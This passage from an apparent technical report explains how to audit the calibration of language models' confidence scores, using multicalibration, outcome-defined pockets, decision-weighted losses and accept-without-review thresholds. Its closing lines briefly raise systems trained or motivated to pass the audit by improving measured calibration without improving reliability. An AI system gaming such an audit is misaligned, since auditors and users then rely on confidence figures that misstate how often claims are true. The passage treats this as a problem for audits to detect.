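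The most obvious way to divide claims is by subject. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) contrast questions about US state capitals with requests for citations to theorems in functional analysis, which they expect a model to get right much less often.

The form of a claim also matters, partly because it affects how reliable the label is. A date is quick to look up. Whether a quantity counts as true depends on how much rounding the auditor allows. Claims about causes often stay unresolved because studies conflict, and forecasts can't be checked until their deadlines. A claim of absence, such as "no trial has compared these two drugs", is especially hard to label correctly. One counterexample refutes it, but only a thorough search can support it, and a hurried checker who finds no counterexample will mark it true.

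The auditor needs to measure difficulty without using the labels. They could count how many sources mention the subject, or ask an expert to rate each claim without seeing the system's confidence. They can also divide claims by source, for example separating those that cite a document from those made from memory, and by what would happen if someone relied on a false one.

Whoever assigns claims to types should see neither the labels nor the stated confidences. For large logs, Detommaso and colleagues tried two automatic methods: grouping prompts with similar meanings, and asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Sorting errors distort the measured gaps. If a tenth of the claims sorted as statistics are simple facts, and the true gaps are 20 points for statistics and −5 for facts, the measured gap for statistics falls to 17.5 points.

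Five attributes with four values each give 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 10,000 claims would average about ten per combination. It is more practical to declare the single attributes and a few pairs that seem likely to matter.

### One claim, many groups

Suppose a system claims, with 90% confidence, that a certain drug cuts relapses by 30%. This is both a medical claim and a statistical one. The auditor has labelled 2,000 of the system's claims at 90%:

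| Kind of claim | Claims | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and statistical | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| Medical only | 300 | 276 | 92% |
| Statistical only | 300 | 216 | 72% |
| Neither | 1,300 | 1,244 | 96% |

Of all the claims, 90% are true, compared with 85% of medical claims, 70% of statistical claims and 64% of claims that are both. The drug claim belongs to all four groups, so we could use any of these figures to decide how far to trust it.

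Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Choosing the narrowest group doesn't solve it, because the auditor could keep narrowing the group to claims about drug trials, then to trials in psychiatry, then to trials from one year. Eventually the group would contain only the drug claim, and the share of true claims in it would be either 0% or 100%.

Choosing a group by relevance doesn't settle the matter either. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a student, Karl, about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of exams he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that practically every interpretation of probability has some version of this problem, according to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021). *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model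 Predictions* (2026) replies that it isn't really a problem, because people construct probabilities and no event has a single true one.

Dawid's own reply starts from the forecasts instead of the groups. He lets a forecaster state any probabilities, then tests them on more and more selections of cases. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall but fails when tested on only the odd days. The strictest test uses every selection that someone could make using a given body of information. Dawid proved that any two forecasters who use only that information and pass this test agree more and more closely in the long run.

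The probabilities that pass the test are therefore unique in a sense, but only for a given set of information. A forecaster with more information would give different probabilities. Among the claims that the first forecaster puts at 40%, the better-informed one might put some at 10% and others at 70%, though these would still average 40%. The result holds only as the number of forecasts approaches infinity, so it doesn't determine the probability in any single case. Also, no method can guarantee forecasts that pass the test.

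Dawid concludes that "objective" individual risks don't exist, but that a forecaster whose probabilities pass a good set of tests deserves limited trust. He also notes that probabilities based on a few simple characteristics are cruder but easier to get right. An auditor who divides claims only by subject and form should therefore report that "70% of statistical claims at this level are true", not that the drug claim has a 70% chance of being true.

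### Two forecasters who disagree

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that data can settle most of the disagreement between two forecasters who divide the same cases differently. Suppose Ann predicts by subject, giving medical claims an 85% chance of being correct and all others 91%, while Ben predicts by form, giving statistical claims 70% and all others 95%. Each is right on average about the groups they chose.

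They set a tolerance of 5 points and collect the claims on which Ann's figure is higher than Ben's by more than that. These are the 400 statistical claims. Ann's figures for them average about 90% and Ben's average 70%, so they can't both be right. Of these claims, 70% are true, so Ann lowers her figures by 20 points, to 65% for the medical claims and 72% for the rest. Her new figures are closer to the actual rates of 64% and 72% than Ben's, which are 70% for both groups.

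Next they collect the claims on which Ben's figure is more than 5 points higher than Ann's. These are the 300 non-statistical medical claims. Ann gives them 85%, Ben gives them 95%, and 92% are true. Ann is further off, so she changes her figure to 92%. No disagreement above 5 points remains, so they stop.

The procedure always ends because each correction lowers one forecaster's Brier score by the group's share of the claims times the square of the gap, and a Brier score can't fall below zero. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the two forecasters' methods are, but neither forecaster must have used that data to build their forecasts.

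Roth and colleagues stress that this guarantees agreement, not truth. Two forecasters who both ignore whether a claim cites a source can agree perfectly while both are wrong about uncited claims. Forecasters may also still disagree about a small share of cases, and Roth and colleagues suggest giving those cases extra human attention, which is practical because there are few of them. In an audit, then, a critic who thinks the claim types are badly chosen can propose others. If the two divisions lead to very different probabilities for many claims, a modest number of new labels will show that at least one is wrong.

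### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require calibration in many groups at once, which avoids having to choose a single division. A predictor is multicalibrated for a declared collection of groups if it is calibrated, within some tolerance, at every confidence level in every group. The groups can overlap, so if the auditor has declared the medical group, the statistical group and their intersection, the drug claim counts in all three. The researchers proposed multicalibration as a standard of fairness because a lender could be calibrated for a disadvantaged community as a whole by predicting the same low chance of repayment for everyone in it, which would hurt those who were likely to repay.

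Detommaso and colleagues adapted the method to language models' confidence scores. For each combination of group and confidence level, their algorithm computes a weighted gap, which is the combination's share of all claims times the square of its calibration gap. It finds the combination with the largest weighted gap, shifts the confidence of those claims by the calibration gap, and searches again. An auditor can follow the same steps without changing the system, because the shift only removes an error already found from the auditor's calculations so that the next search can find a different one.

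For the 2,000 claims in the table, suppose the auditor has declared three groups: all claims, medical claims and statistical claims. The search goes as follows:

| Round | Largest weighted gap | Share of claims | Gap in points | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statistical claims at 90% | 20% | +20 | 0.0080 |
| 2 | All claims still at 90% | 80% | −5 | 0.0020 |
| 3 | Medical claims now at 70% | 5% | +6 | 0.0002 |

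In round 1 the medical claims also look overconfident, by 5 points. Once the auditor moves all the statistical claims to 70%, the average confidence of the medical claims falls to 85%, which matches the share that are true. The medical claims looked overconfident mostly because some of them were also statistical claims. An auditor who tested the two types separately would have found both problems but missed the connection between them.

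Before making each correction, the auditor should test the finding on new claims. For round 1, 25 new statistical claims at 90% confidence are enough. If the auditor confirms the finding when six or more are false, there is about a 3% chance of wrongly confirming it for a calibrated system, and about an 81% chance of confirming it for a system that is right 70% of the time. Confirming the 5-point underconfidence in round 2 takes about 180 claims, and confirming the 6-point gap in round 3 would take about 370. The round 3 gap was measured on only 100 claims, where chance alone typically shifts it by 4 or 5 points, so the auditor may reasonably stop there.

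Weighting by size makes the search efficient but allows larger gaps in small groups. In the version that Detommaso and colleagues use, the average squared gap in a group may be as large as the tolerance divided by the group's share of the claims. With a tolerance of 0.001, a group that holds half the claims passes if its typical gap is below 4.5 points, but a group that holds 1% passes with a typical gap of up to 32 points. The rule is looser for small groups because a random sample measures them less precisely. An auditor who cares about a rare type needs to sample it more heavily and apply a separate standard to it.

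*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that the number of labelled examples needed to learn a multicalibrated predictor grows as 1/ε³, ignoring slowly growing factors, where ε is the largest error allowed in any group, weighted by the group's size. For ordinary calibration it grows only as 1/ε², because a predictor can be calibrated by stating the overall average every time. Reducing the error from 10 points to 1 therefore takes 100 times as many examples for calibration and 1,000 times as many for multicalibration. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) show in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* that the same improvement takes about 316 times as many examples if the predictor only has to be calibrated overall and right on average in each group, provided it may randomise.

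These results concern building a predictor that works for any pattern of outcomes. An auditor has the easier task of measuring an existing system's gaps. The higher rate applies only when the list of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks. With a fixed list, the rate for multicalibration is also 1/ε², because the groups divide the claims into a fixed number of cells and a learner can estimate the average in each. That number can still be large, since ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 cells.

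### False alarms

Eight claim types at five confidence levels give 40 groups to test. If the system is perfectly calibrated in all of them and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the audit will raise two false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, there is an 87% chance of at least one.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so with 40 groups, each is tested at the 0.125% level. The chance of any false alarm in the whole audit then stays below 5%, even if the groups overlap. But this requires more data. Detecting that claims stated at 90% are true only 85% of the time takes about 250 claims in a single test, and about 580 per group with 40 groups. A more lenient correction limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. This is good enough for a first search whose findings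 will be tested again.

Small groups produce the wildest estimates, and partial pooling tames them by moving each group's measured gap towards the overall gap. The adjusted figure is

*w* × (group's gap) + (1 − *w*) × (overall gap), with *w* = τ² / (τ² + SE²),

where τ is the typical size of real differences between groups and SE is the standard error of the group's gap. Suppose the overall gap is zero, τ is 5 points, and a group shows a gap of 20 points at 90% confidence. If the group has 20 claims, its standard error is 6.7 points and the adjusted gap is only 7 points. If it has 400 claims, the adjusted gap is 18 points.

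Pooling reduces the average error across all the groups, but the pooled estimate for an unusual group can be badly wrong. If the 20 claims are about drug doses and the system is overconfident by 20 points on them, the pooled estimate hides most of that overconfidence. The auditor should publish the unadjusted gap and its interval alongside the pooled estimate.

When an auditor searches widely for miscalibrated groups of claims, the best protection against false findings is to confirm them on separate data. Suppose the auditor checks 100 claims in each of 40 groups, all of them calibrated at 90%. The measured gap between confidence and accuracy has a standard error of 3 points in each group, so the worst group will typically look overconfident by 6 or 7 points by chance. On fresh claims, the same group will show no gap on average. The confirmation sample also needs a milder correction for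 multiple comparisons, because the auditor tests only the few groups that the search picked out.

An audit of declared groups can overlook any group that nobody thought to declare, as *Clustered Calibration* (2025) points out. Splitting the data lets software look for such groups, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking for Skin Cancer Detection* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) applies a test of this kind to algorithms that estimate melanoma risk. Models trained on one part of the data predict where an algorithm's risk estimates are too high or too low, and the other part shows whether those predictions hold. A positive result means that the estimates for at least one subgroup are off by more than a chosen tolerance. The researchers then have to work out which subgroup it is by seeing which patient characteristics affect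 the result most.

### Letting outcomes define the groups

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, also learn groups from data, but without using the audited model's errors. They randomly assign 40% of the data to building any models they need, 30% to discovering groups and 30% to the audit. On the discovery data, they train a random forest to predict the outcome. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of simple questions. Two cases count as similar if many trees sort them into the same final branch. The researchers cluster similar cases into groups, which they call pockets.

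A second set of pockets uses a simpler linear model, which is better at isolating errors that follow one strong predictor. The researchers then freeze the rules for both sets, assign the audit cases to pockets and compare the average prediction with the average outcome in each. Because the pockets don't depend on any model's errors, researchers can use the same ones to compare several models.

The researchers test a pocket only if it has at least 100 audit cases and, for yes-or-no outcomes, at least ten expected cases of each outcome. Hospital data must also come from at least 15 hospitals, with no single hospital supplying more than a fifth of the pocket's cases. Pockets that don't meet these requirements are reported as untested and never merged with others to make a test possible. For the rest, the researchers simulate how large the most extreme result would be by chance and widen all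 the intervals accordingly. This accounts for multiple testing and for related cases from the same hospital.

They applied the method to a commercial score that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The score predicted costs, so the researchers converted it into a predicted number of chronic conditions. They used 48,784 synthetic records modelled on real patients. The converted score was accurate on average, predicting 1.35 conditions per patient against 1.36 observed, but it was wrong in all five pockets of the main set. It was 0.78 conditions too low in the sickest pocket, which held a third of the records, and 0.19 to 0.72 too high in the other four. In a linear pocket holding the 3% of records with the most earlier conditions, it predicted 4.3 conditions against 7.7 observed.

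Pockets can also show why errors differ between two groups of people. The score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. One reason was that 49% of Black patients' records fell in the sickest pocket, compared with 33% of White patients'. But within that pocket, the difference was still 0.61. If a chatbot is more overconfident in Hindi than in English, an auditor could similarly check whether Hindi speakers ask harder questions or whether the chatbot is worse calibrated on equally hard ones.

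By contrast, APACHE IVa, which estimates intensive-care patients' risk of death, overestimated mortality overall, predicting 11.0% against 8.1% observed. In the lowest-risk pocket it predicted more than twice the observed rate, 5.4% against 2.4%. In a moderate-risk pocket it was about right, at 5.7% against 5.4%, so lowering every prediction to fix the average could create an error there. A fourth pocket, of neurological patients, was not tested because one hospital supplied too many of them. Modenesi and colleagues added this analysis after looking at the audit data, so they call it exploratory. Two public chest X-ray classifiers, which they recalibrated first, again had opposite errors that cancelled overall.

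The method hasn't had a comparable test on a language model's claims, but an auditor could apply it by recording features of each claim and using truth as the outcome. It would then group claims that are about equally likely to be true. Its main weakness is that it can miss calibration errors that cancel out within a group. Suppose claims about sport and claims about music are both true 80% of the time, but the system gives 90% to the first and 70% to the second. The forest wouldn't separate them, because they are equally likely to be true, so the errors would cancel out. In simulations, the combined method located a small planted error better than every alternative in 12 of 15 scenarios. In both scenarios where the error followed a feature unrelated to the outcome, it lost to a method that had learned from the model's own errors.

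The method checks only the average within each pocket, so it can miss overconfidence at 95% when underconfidence at 60% offsets it. Its false-alarm rate also rose to 9% when the cases came from 150 clusters of unequal size with strongly related outcomes. An audit with many claims per document could have the same problem and would need a stricter threshold.

### Testing errors against declared features

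*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test designed for language models, as part of a method called RADAR. The paper gives the example of a model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time, but whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. Its ECE is zero, yet anyone who can recognise a time conversion can predict exactly when it will fail.

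The auditor first declares the features of a question and answer that might matter, and a rule for measuring how similar two answers are in those features. Each answer's residual is its label minus its stated confidence. In the example, a correct answer has a residual of 0.2 and a wrong one has −0.8. For every pair of answers to different prompts, the test multiplies the two residuals and the answers' similarity together, then averages the products. The average is positive if similar answers tend to err in the same direction.

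Suppose two answers have a similarity of 1 if both or neither involve a time conversion, and 0 otherwise. Conversions make up 20% of the answers and are all wrong, so the average is (0.2 × 0.8)² + (0.8 × 0.2)² = 0.051. If the auditor declares no features and treats all answers as equally similar, the average is the square of the mean residual, which is zero. The test can find the fault only because the auditor recorded which answers involve conversions.

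The test must exclude pairs from the same prompt, because answers to one prompt tend to repeat the same mistake, and this repetition could be mistaken for a pattern in the features. RADAR averages the answers within each prompt and compares only across prompts. It estimates what chance could produce by giving each prompt a random weight and recalculating the statistic many times.

In simulations with two subgroups whose errors cancelled at each confidence level, the test found the errors, but a version that used only the confidence scores did not. When the confidence scores were distorted in the same way for everyone, the version that used only those scores did better. Across seven simulated settings with no error, the test raised a false alarm 4.9% to 5.9% of the time, against a target of 5%. A version that learned its features from data raised a false alarm 6.3% of the time in one setting.

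Because RADAR works directly with the difference between confidence and truth, it can detect the sport and music errors that the pockets would miss, as long as the auditor has declared subject as a feature. But it gives a single result for all the features, whereas Modenesi and colleagues report the size and direction of the error in each pocket. After a rejection, the auditor still has to use fresh data to find out which claims caused it. The test also assumes that different prompts are independent, so if 30 prompts are about the same report, the auditor should treat them as one unit.

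A RADAR test that finds nothing is also harder to interpret. As with T-Cal, passing does not show that the remaining error is small, and the auditor may also have declared the wrong features. But the pockets come with intervals. For a mortality model built for comparison with APACHE IVa, Modenesi and colleagues could rule out an average error of more than 1.1 points in the low-risk pocket. They could draw no conclusion about the neurological patients, and they list that pocket as untested in their report.

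## Auditing the claims on which decisions depend

The measures described so far count a false release date and a false drug dose as equal errors, even though the consequences differ for someone who acts on them. A claim matters if someone who believed it would act differently and would be harmed if it were false. To audit such claims, the auditor has to find out what users do with them and how much harm a false one would cause.

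### What acting on a false claim costs

In the earlier example, a system stated 1,000 claims with 90% confidence. Of the 800 simple facts, 95% were true, and of the 200 statistical claims, 70% were true. Suppose that acting on a true claim gains 1, acting on a false one loses 9, and not acting gains and loses nothing.

| Claim type | True | False | Result of acting on all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
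| Simple facts | 760 | 40 | 760 − 9 × 40 = +400 |
| Statistical claims | 140 | 60 | 140 − 9 × 60 = −400 |
| All | 900 | 100 | 0 |

A user who acts on every claim breaks even, as the stated 90% implies. A user who knew how the two types differed would act only on the simple facts and gain 400.

The costs determine how confident a user should be before acting. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives the general rule for decisions with two options. If acting on a false claim costs *a* and failing to act on a true one costs *b*, then at probability *p* the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a* for acting and *pb* for holding back. The two are equal at *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 9/10 in the example. If acting on a false claim cost 99 instead of 9, the break-even point would be 99%. Even with a perfectly calibrated system, someone who still acted at 90% would lose an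 average of 9 more per claim than by holding back, and would need a higher threshold to avoid that loss.

Someone other than the auditor usually has to specify the harms and benefits of an action. Hoessly (2026) warns in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* that such calculations become arbitrary when the threshold doesn't reflect the action's real harms and benefits. If users disagree about these, the auditor can repeat the calculation over a range of plausible thresholds, as medical researchers do when they evaluate risk models.

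### Gaps that change a decision

A simple audit weighted by stakes multiplies each calibration gap by what is at stake. In the example, a claim that turns out false instead of true leaves the user 10 worse off, so the shortfall is the number of claims acted on, times the gap, times 10. For the statistical claims, the shortfall is 200 × 0.20 × 10 = 400. The factual claims have a surplus of 400, so the weighted gaps cancel in the total, as the unweighted ones did. The auditor therefore has to report the gaps separately for each type of claim.

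The size of a gap doesn't show whether it leads anyone to the wrong decision. In the table of 1,000 claims used to compute the calibration error, the system stated 60%, 80%, 90% or 99%. With the same costs as above, a user who trusts these numbers acts on the claims at 90% and 99%:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Gap in points | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 3 | 0 | −90 |
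| 99% | 200 | 7 | +180 | +40 |

At 90%, the gap is only 3 points, but it turns a break-even decision into a losing one. The gap and the shortfall are both larger at 99%, but acting on those claims is still right because 92% of them are true. The 5-point gaps at 60% and 80% don't harm this user, who is right not to act on those claims.

An even larger calibration error can leave decisions unchanged. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who says 40% when the chance of rain is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The ECE is 20 points, but people who take an umbrella whenever the forecast is 50% or more would make the same choices with corrected forecasts. Decisions are most sensitive to miscalibration near the threshold, as *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* notes for medical treatment.

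Hoessly shows that two proportions are enough to check a threshold *t*. Acting only on the claims at or above *t* beats acting on none exactly when the share of those claims that are true exceeds *t*, and beats acting on all exactly when the share of true claims among the rest is below *t*. The average gain per claim acted on is (share true − *t*)/(1 − *t*), where acting on a true claim gains 1. In the table, 445 (89%) of the 500 claims at 90% or above are true, so a user with a 90% threshold loses 0.1 per claim, or 50 in all. Of the 500 claims below 90%, 67% are true, so the user is right not to act on them.

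Claims that pass both checks can still cause losses. If acting on a false claim lost the user 8 instead of 9, acting on all 1,000 claims in the first example would gain 100, but the user would still lose 340 on the statistical ones. Some medical researchers call miscalibration harmful only if it makes using a model worse than treating everyone or treating no one. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues argue that it is also harmful if correcting it would substantially improve the results. Their definition is more useful for an audit.

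Underconfidence can also lead to worse decisions. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested typed decision models, which read a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and return a probability for each answer. Jev, a commercial model of this kind, was underconfident on every question in the main calibration tests, so it overstated the chance that its top answer was wrong. One task was to set the priority of customer-support tickets, with different penalties for setting it too high and too low. Choosing the priority with the lowest expected penalty according to Jev's probabilities could lead to a higher penalty than taking its top answer. But Jev was overconfident when the researchers removed a line from the tickets so that two priorities fitted equally well. It still gave its top choice a probability of 89% on average.

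### Bounding the loss from trusting a forecast

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) turns this comparison of expected and actual results into a definition. A forecaster is decision calibrated for a set of users if the average loss each user would calculate from the forecasts equals the average loss they would actually incur, whether they follow their own decision rule or another user's. Users then know their average loss in advance, and none could do better by adopting another user's rule. Neither holds in the table above, where the user expects to gain 180 but loses 50, and would have gained 40 by copying a more cautious user who acts only at 99%.

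The definition makes an audit easier because it covers only the decisions that people face. The data needed for full calibration can grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, such as the diseases in a skin diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues show that it grows much more slowly if users choose among a limited number of actions. However, the definition covers only average results, and only for decisions based on the forecast alone. The 800 facts and 200 statistical claims pass because a user who sees only "90%" expects to break even and does. Zhao and colleagues note that users who also consider other information need multicalibration. An auditor should therefore compare expected and actual results within each claim type.

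Often the auditor doesn't know what decisions people will make. For this case, Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss, which is the most that any user could gain if the true frequencies replaced the stated confidences. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, this loss is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE. A low ECE therefore limits the loss for every user who relies only on the stated confidence, but a particular user may lose much less than the upper bound. In the four-level table, the ECE is 0.048, so the upper bound is 0.096, but the user who acts at 90% instead of 99% loses only 0.009 per claim on this scale.

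A system can have a small distance to calibration and still mislead people who use its probabilities to make decisions. Suppose three quarters of a system's claims are true, and it assigns a probability of 74% to every true claim and 76% to every false one (example adapted from Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025, *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*). Its distance to calibration is at most 0.01, but someone who acts on claims rated 75% or above would act on all of the false claims and none of the true ones.

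Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error as a compromise. For each range of confidence, the auditor multiplies the share of claims in that range by their average gap, and the error is the largest absolute value of this product over all ranges. Unlike the ECE, it can be estimated reliably even when confidences can take any value. A user who acts above a threshold could gain at most twice this error by switching to another rule of the same form. This bound doesn't cover rules such as taking an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%, but few people would follow such rules.

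*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why some compromise is necessary. If every claim has its own confidence, such as 0.7312, then someone looking back at a sample could pick the right action for each claim separately, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would seem to have caused its users large losses. Under the paper's measure, users round the confidence before acting on it, which removes the restriction on rules. The problem doesn't arise when a system uses only a few round numbers for its confidence.

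### Accepting claims without review

Many organisations let software act on answers whose confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to a person. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) tested how often the answers accepted without review under such a rule are as accurate as promised, for example at least 95% right. They compared Jev with five versions of Laya, an open typed decision model. In the main task, a model read a short request to a digital assistant and chose which of five descriptions matched what the user wanted.

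The obvious way to set the threshold is to label a sample of answers and take the lowest threshold above which at least 95% of the sampled answers are right. Brom and Weigang call this the point rule. The threshold it picks tends to be one where the true accuracy is also about 95%, so chance decides which side of the target the true accuracy falls on, and it falls below about half the time.

To measure this, they treated a set of labelled answers, usually 2,000, as the whole population. They drew thousands of calibration samples from it, used each sample to set a threshold, and checked that threshold against the full set. They counted a method as failing if its thresholds missed the target in clearly more than 5% of the samples. The point rule failed in 147 of 190 evaluations, which varied the model, the target and the data. A method called Learn then Test failed in none of them.

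Learn then Test works down from the highest threshold that accepts at least 59 answers, since even a perfect record on fewer couldn't pass. At each threshold it calculates how likely a sample at least this good would be if only 95% of the accepted answers were right. If that probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes and the method tries the next one down. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. With 400 accepted answers, the point rule needs 380 to be right, while Learn then Test needs 388.

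Testing many thresholds would normally increase the risk of a false result, but the fixed order prevents this. The method can end on a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one it reaches, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The guarantee is exact only if the thresholds are also set before anyone looks at the sample. Brom and Weigang took theirs from the sample, as is common in practice, so their guarantee was approximate.

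The guarantee costs extra reviews, especially with a weak model. The average number of answers accepted per 1,000 was:

| Model | Point rule | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 659 | 478 |
| Laya, trained further on the task | 737 | 652 |
| Laya, as released | 277 | 89 |

Learn then Test met its guarantee in every sample, but in some samples it did so with a threshold that accepted nothing, so everything went to a person.

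Both methods use confidence only to rank answers. A user who knows how bad a wrong automatic action is relative to a review can instead calculate the threshold directly, but this works only if the model is calibrated near that threshold. If a wrong action is as bad as ten reviews, the best rule for a calibrated model is to accept answers with confidence above 90%. With Jev, this rule gave an average loss equivalent to 0.248 reviews per answer, close to the 0.234 for a threshold fitted to labelled data. With the multilingual version of Laya, which was overconfident, the loss was 0.99, about the same as reviewing every answer.

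### Where the guarantee stops

Learn then Test assumes that new answers come from the same population as the calibration sample. Brom and Weigang checked six of their cases on about 3,000 further requests from the same dataset in each of two languages. The guarantee held in four cases and failed in two. In the worse case, the model's overall accuracy was 96.5% on the new requests instead of 97.5%, and thresholds meant to guarantee 99% accuracy missed it 30% of the time.

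Changing the language did more damage. They set a threshold for Jev on American English requests, promising that 95% of accepted requests would be right, then applied it to a separate set of requests in 51 other locales, which are combinations of language and region. The promise held in eight of the 51, whichever method had set the threshold. Yet Jev's ECE was at most 3 points in every locale. Its accuracy in English was so high that the threshold accepted more than 99% of requests, and 96.2% of those were right, 1.2 points more than promised. The promise failed in every locale where accuracy fell by at least 1.2 points. Good calibration couldn't prevent this, because a threshold that accepts nearly every request makes little use of the confidence scores.

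Ordinary typing errors had a similar effect. They lowered Jev's accuracy by about 1 or 2 points, but broke the English and Portuguese promises in 9 of 12 tests. A change to the model can also invalidate a threshold. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), further training inflated a model's estimates of danger. With the old threshold, the model wrongly rejected actions in about 13% of the conditions covered by its training, up from 1.7% before. Choosing a new threshold removed the resulting loss. An organisation that accepts answers automatically should therefore keep labelling a random sample of them, and set the threshold again whenever the model, its users or their language changes.

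Even where the guarantee holds, it is an average over all accepted answers. A promise of 90% would hold for the 800 facts and 200 statistical claims together, although 30% of the statistical claims are false. Brom and Weigang found similar differences between kinds of answers in the multilingual version of Laya. After a standard correction, its ECE on Portuguese requests was 0.045 overall but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Small groups inflate the ECE, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. A separate threshold for each kind of answer could help, but there were only about 17 labelled examples for each of the 59 kinds. With separate thresholds and a promise of 99%, the point rule failed in 34% to 85% of trials, and a more cautious rule accepted no answers.

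### Rare claims with high costs

The claims whose errors would do the most harm are often among the rarest, so a random sample contains few of them. If a log holds 98,000 ordinary claims and 2,000 about drug doses, a random sample of 300 will include about six dose claims. The auditor can instead check each type in proportion to its number of claims multiplied by the harm an error would do, provided that the share of true claims is similar in both types. If an error about a dose does 100 times as much harm as any other, about 200 of the 300 checks should go to dose claims. If 90% of dose claims are true, the typical error in their measured accuracy then falls from about 12 percentage points to 2. The auditor can still calculate the log's overall accuracy by weighting each type's accuracy by its share of the log.

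Oversampling can't help when the log contains too few claims to check. Suppose it has only 20 dose claims, all stated at 99% and all true. The auditor can then be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 14%. If a false dose claim does 99 times as much harm as a true one does good, users benefit on average only if the error rate is below 1%. Establishing that with the same confidence would take 299 claims, all true. The auditor could ask the system more dose questions, but the result would apply to real users only if the system handles their questions equally well.

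The alternative is to use evidence from similar claims. If the log also has 300 claims about side effects, all stated at 99% and all true, then pooling the two types gives 320 true claims and an upper limit of 0.9%, just low enough. But this assumes that claims of both types with the same stated confidence are equally likely to be true, an assumption that failed for the facts and the statistical claims. Twenty dose claims are too few to test it well. If 5% of the system's dose claims were false, users would lose 4 per claim by acting on them, but there would still be a 36% chance that all 20 in the log were true. Partial pooling allows for differences between types, but it usually has to estimate the typical size of those differences from the common types.

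If the dose claims pass only with evidence borrowed from another type of claim, and nobody has an independent reason to think the two types are alike, the auditor should conclude that the audit hasn't established their reliability. The claims may still be reliable, but users shouldn't accept them on the strength of the stated confidence, however high it is. Such claims are hard to audit because they are rare, but this also means there are few to review. Sending all 20 to a pharmacist takes far less work than labelling the hundreds needed to justify skipping the review. For a claim that can't be checked quickly, such as a long-range forecast, a user may have to choose an action that is easy to reverse.

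Sometimes more labels wouldn't help either. Brom and Weigang asked the models to predict how fact-checkers had rated political claims on a six-level scale, using only the text of the claim. No confidence threshold could support a promise of even 90% accuracy, and only 45% of Jev's 20 most confident answers were right. The text alone probably doesn't contain enough information to predict the exact rating. When the researchers merged the six levels into two, one for the false side and one for the true side, between 95% and 97% of the 100 most confident answers were right. Asking a less detailed question can therefore make it possible for an audit to support a promise of accuracy.

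### How people read a displayed confidence

When a person makes the decision, a calibrated number helps only if it affects what that person does. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser et al., 2026) tested this on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about house plant care, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was either right or wrong. For example, the wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams twice a day instead of 100.

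Some participants saw only the chatbot's answer. Others also saw sources or a sign of the chatbot's confidence, which was a high or low label, the same information in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence accompanied by sources. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

Participants rated answers shown with high confidence as only slightly more accurate than those shown with low confidence (3.77 compared with 3.62 on a five-point scale). This effect did not differ detectably between right and wrong answers or across the three topics. Participants were somewhat more sceptical of the medical answers, but no better at telling the right dose from the wrong one. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to their trust. Trust fell sharply after a wrong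 answer, and the researchers report that it fell most when the chatbot had seemed confident.

The experiment probably understates the effect a reliable indicator could have. Participants saw a single answer, had nothing at stake, and had no record showing how often the chatbot was right when it said it was 85% confident. People learn over many days to heed a weather forecast, and they might learn to heed a chatbot's confidence in the same way.

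In the researchers' interviews with eight AI users, some took a confidence percentage to be the probability that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its work. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A person who thinks "85%" means "checked" will probably verify less than someone who expects about one answer in seven to be wrong, so the same calibrated number can lead them to opposite decisions.

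An audit of a system that people consult should record, where possible, which claims users acted on as well as which were true. Suppose users act on 70% of the claims shown with 85% confidence and 65% of those shown with 30% confidence. Recalibrating the confidence levels would change few decisions, because users act on both groups at nearly the same rate. Losses from acting on false claims would continue until the product explained its confidence more clearly or withheld the claims that were too risky to act on.

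## When a system is trained or motivated to pass the audit

Most of the errors described so far are unintentional. But developers may train a system on the same scores that an auditor uses, and a company whose sales depend on a good audit has a reason to get one however it can. Some methods improve the measured calibration without making any claim more reliable.

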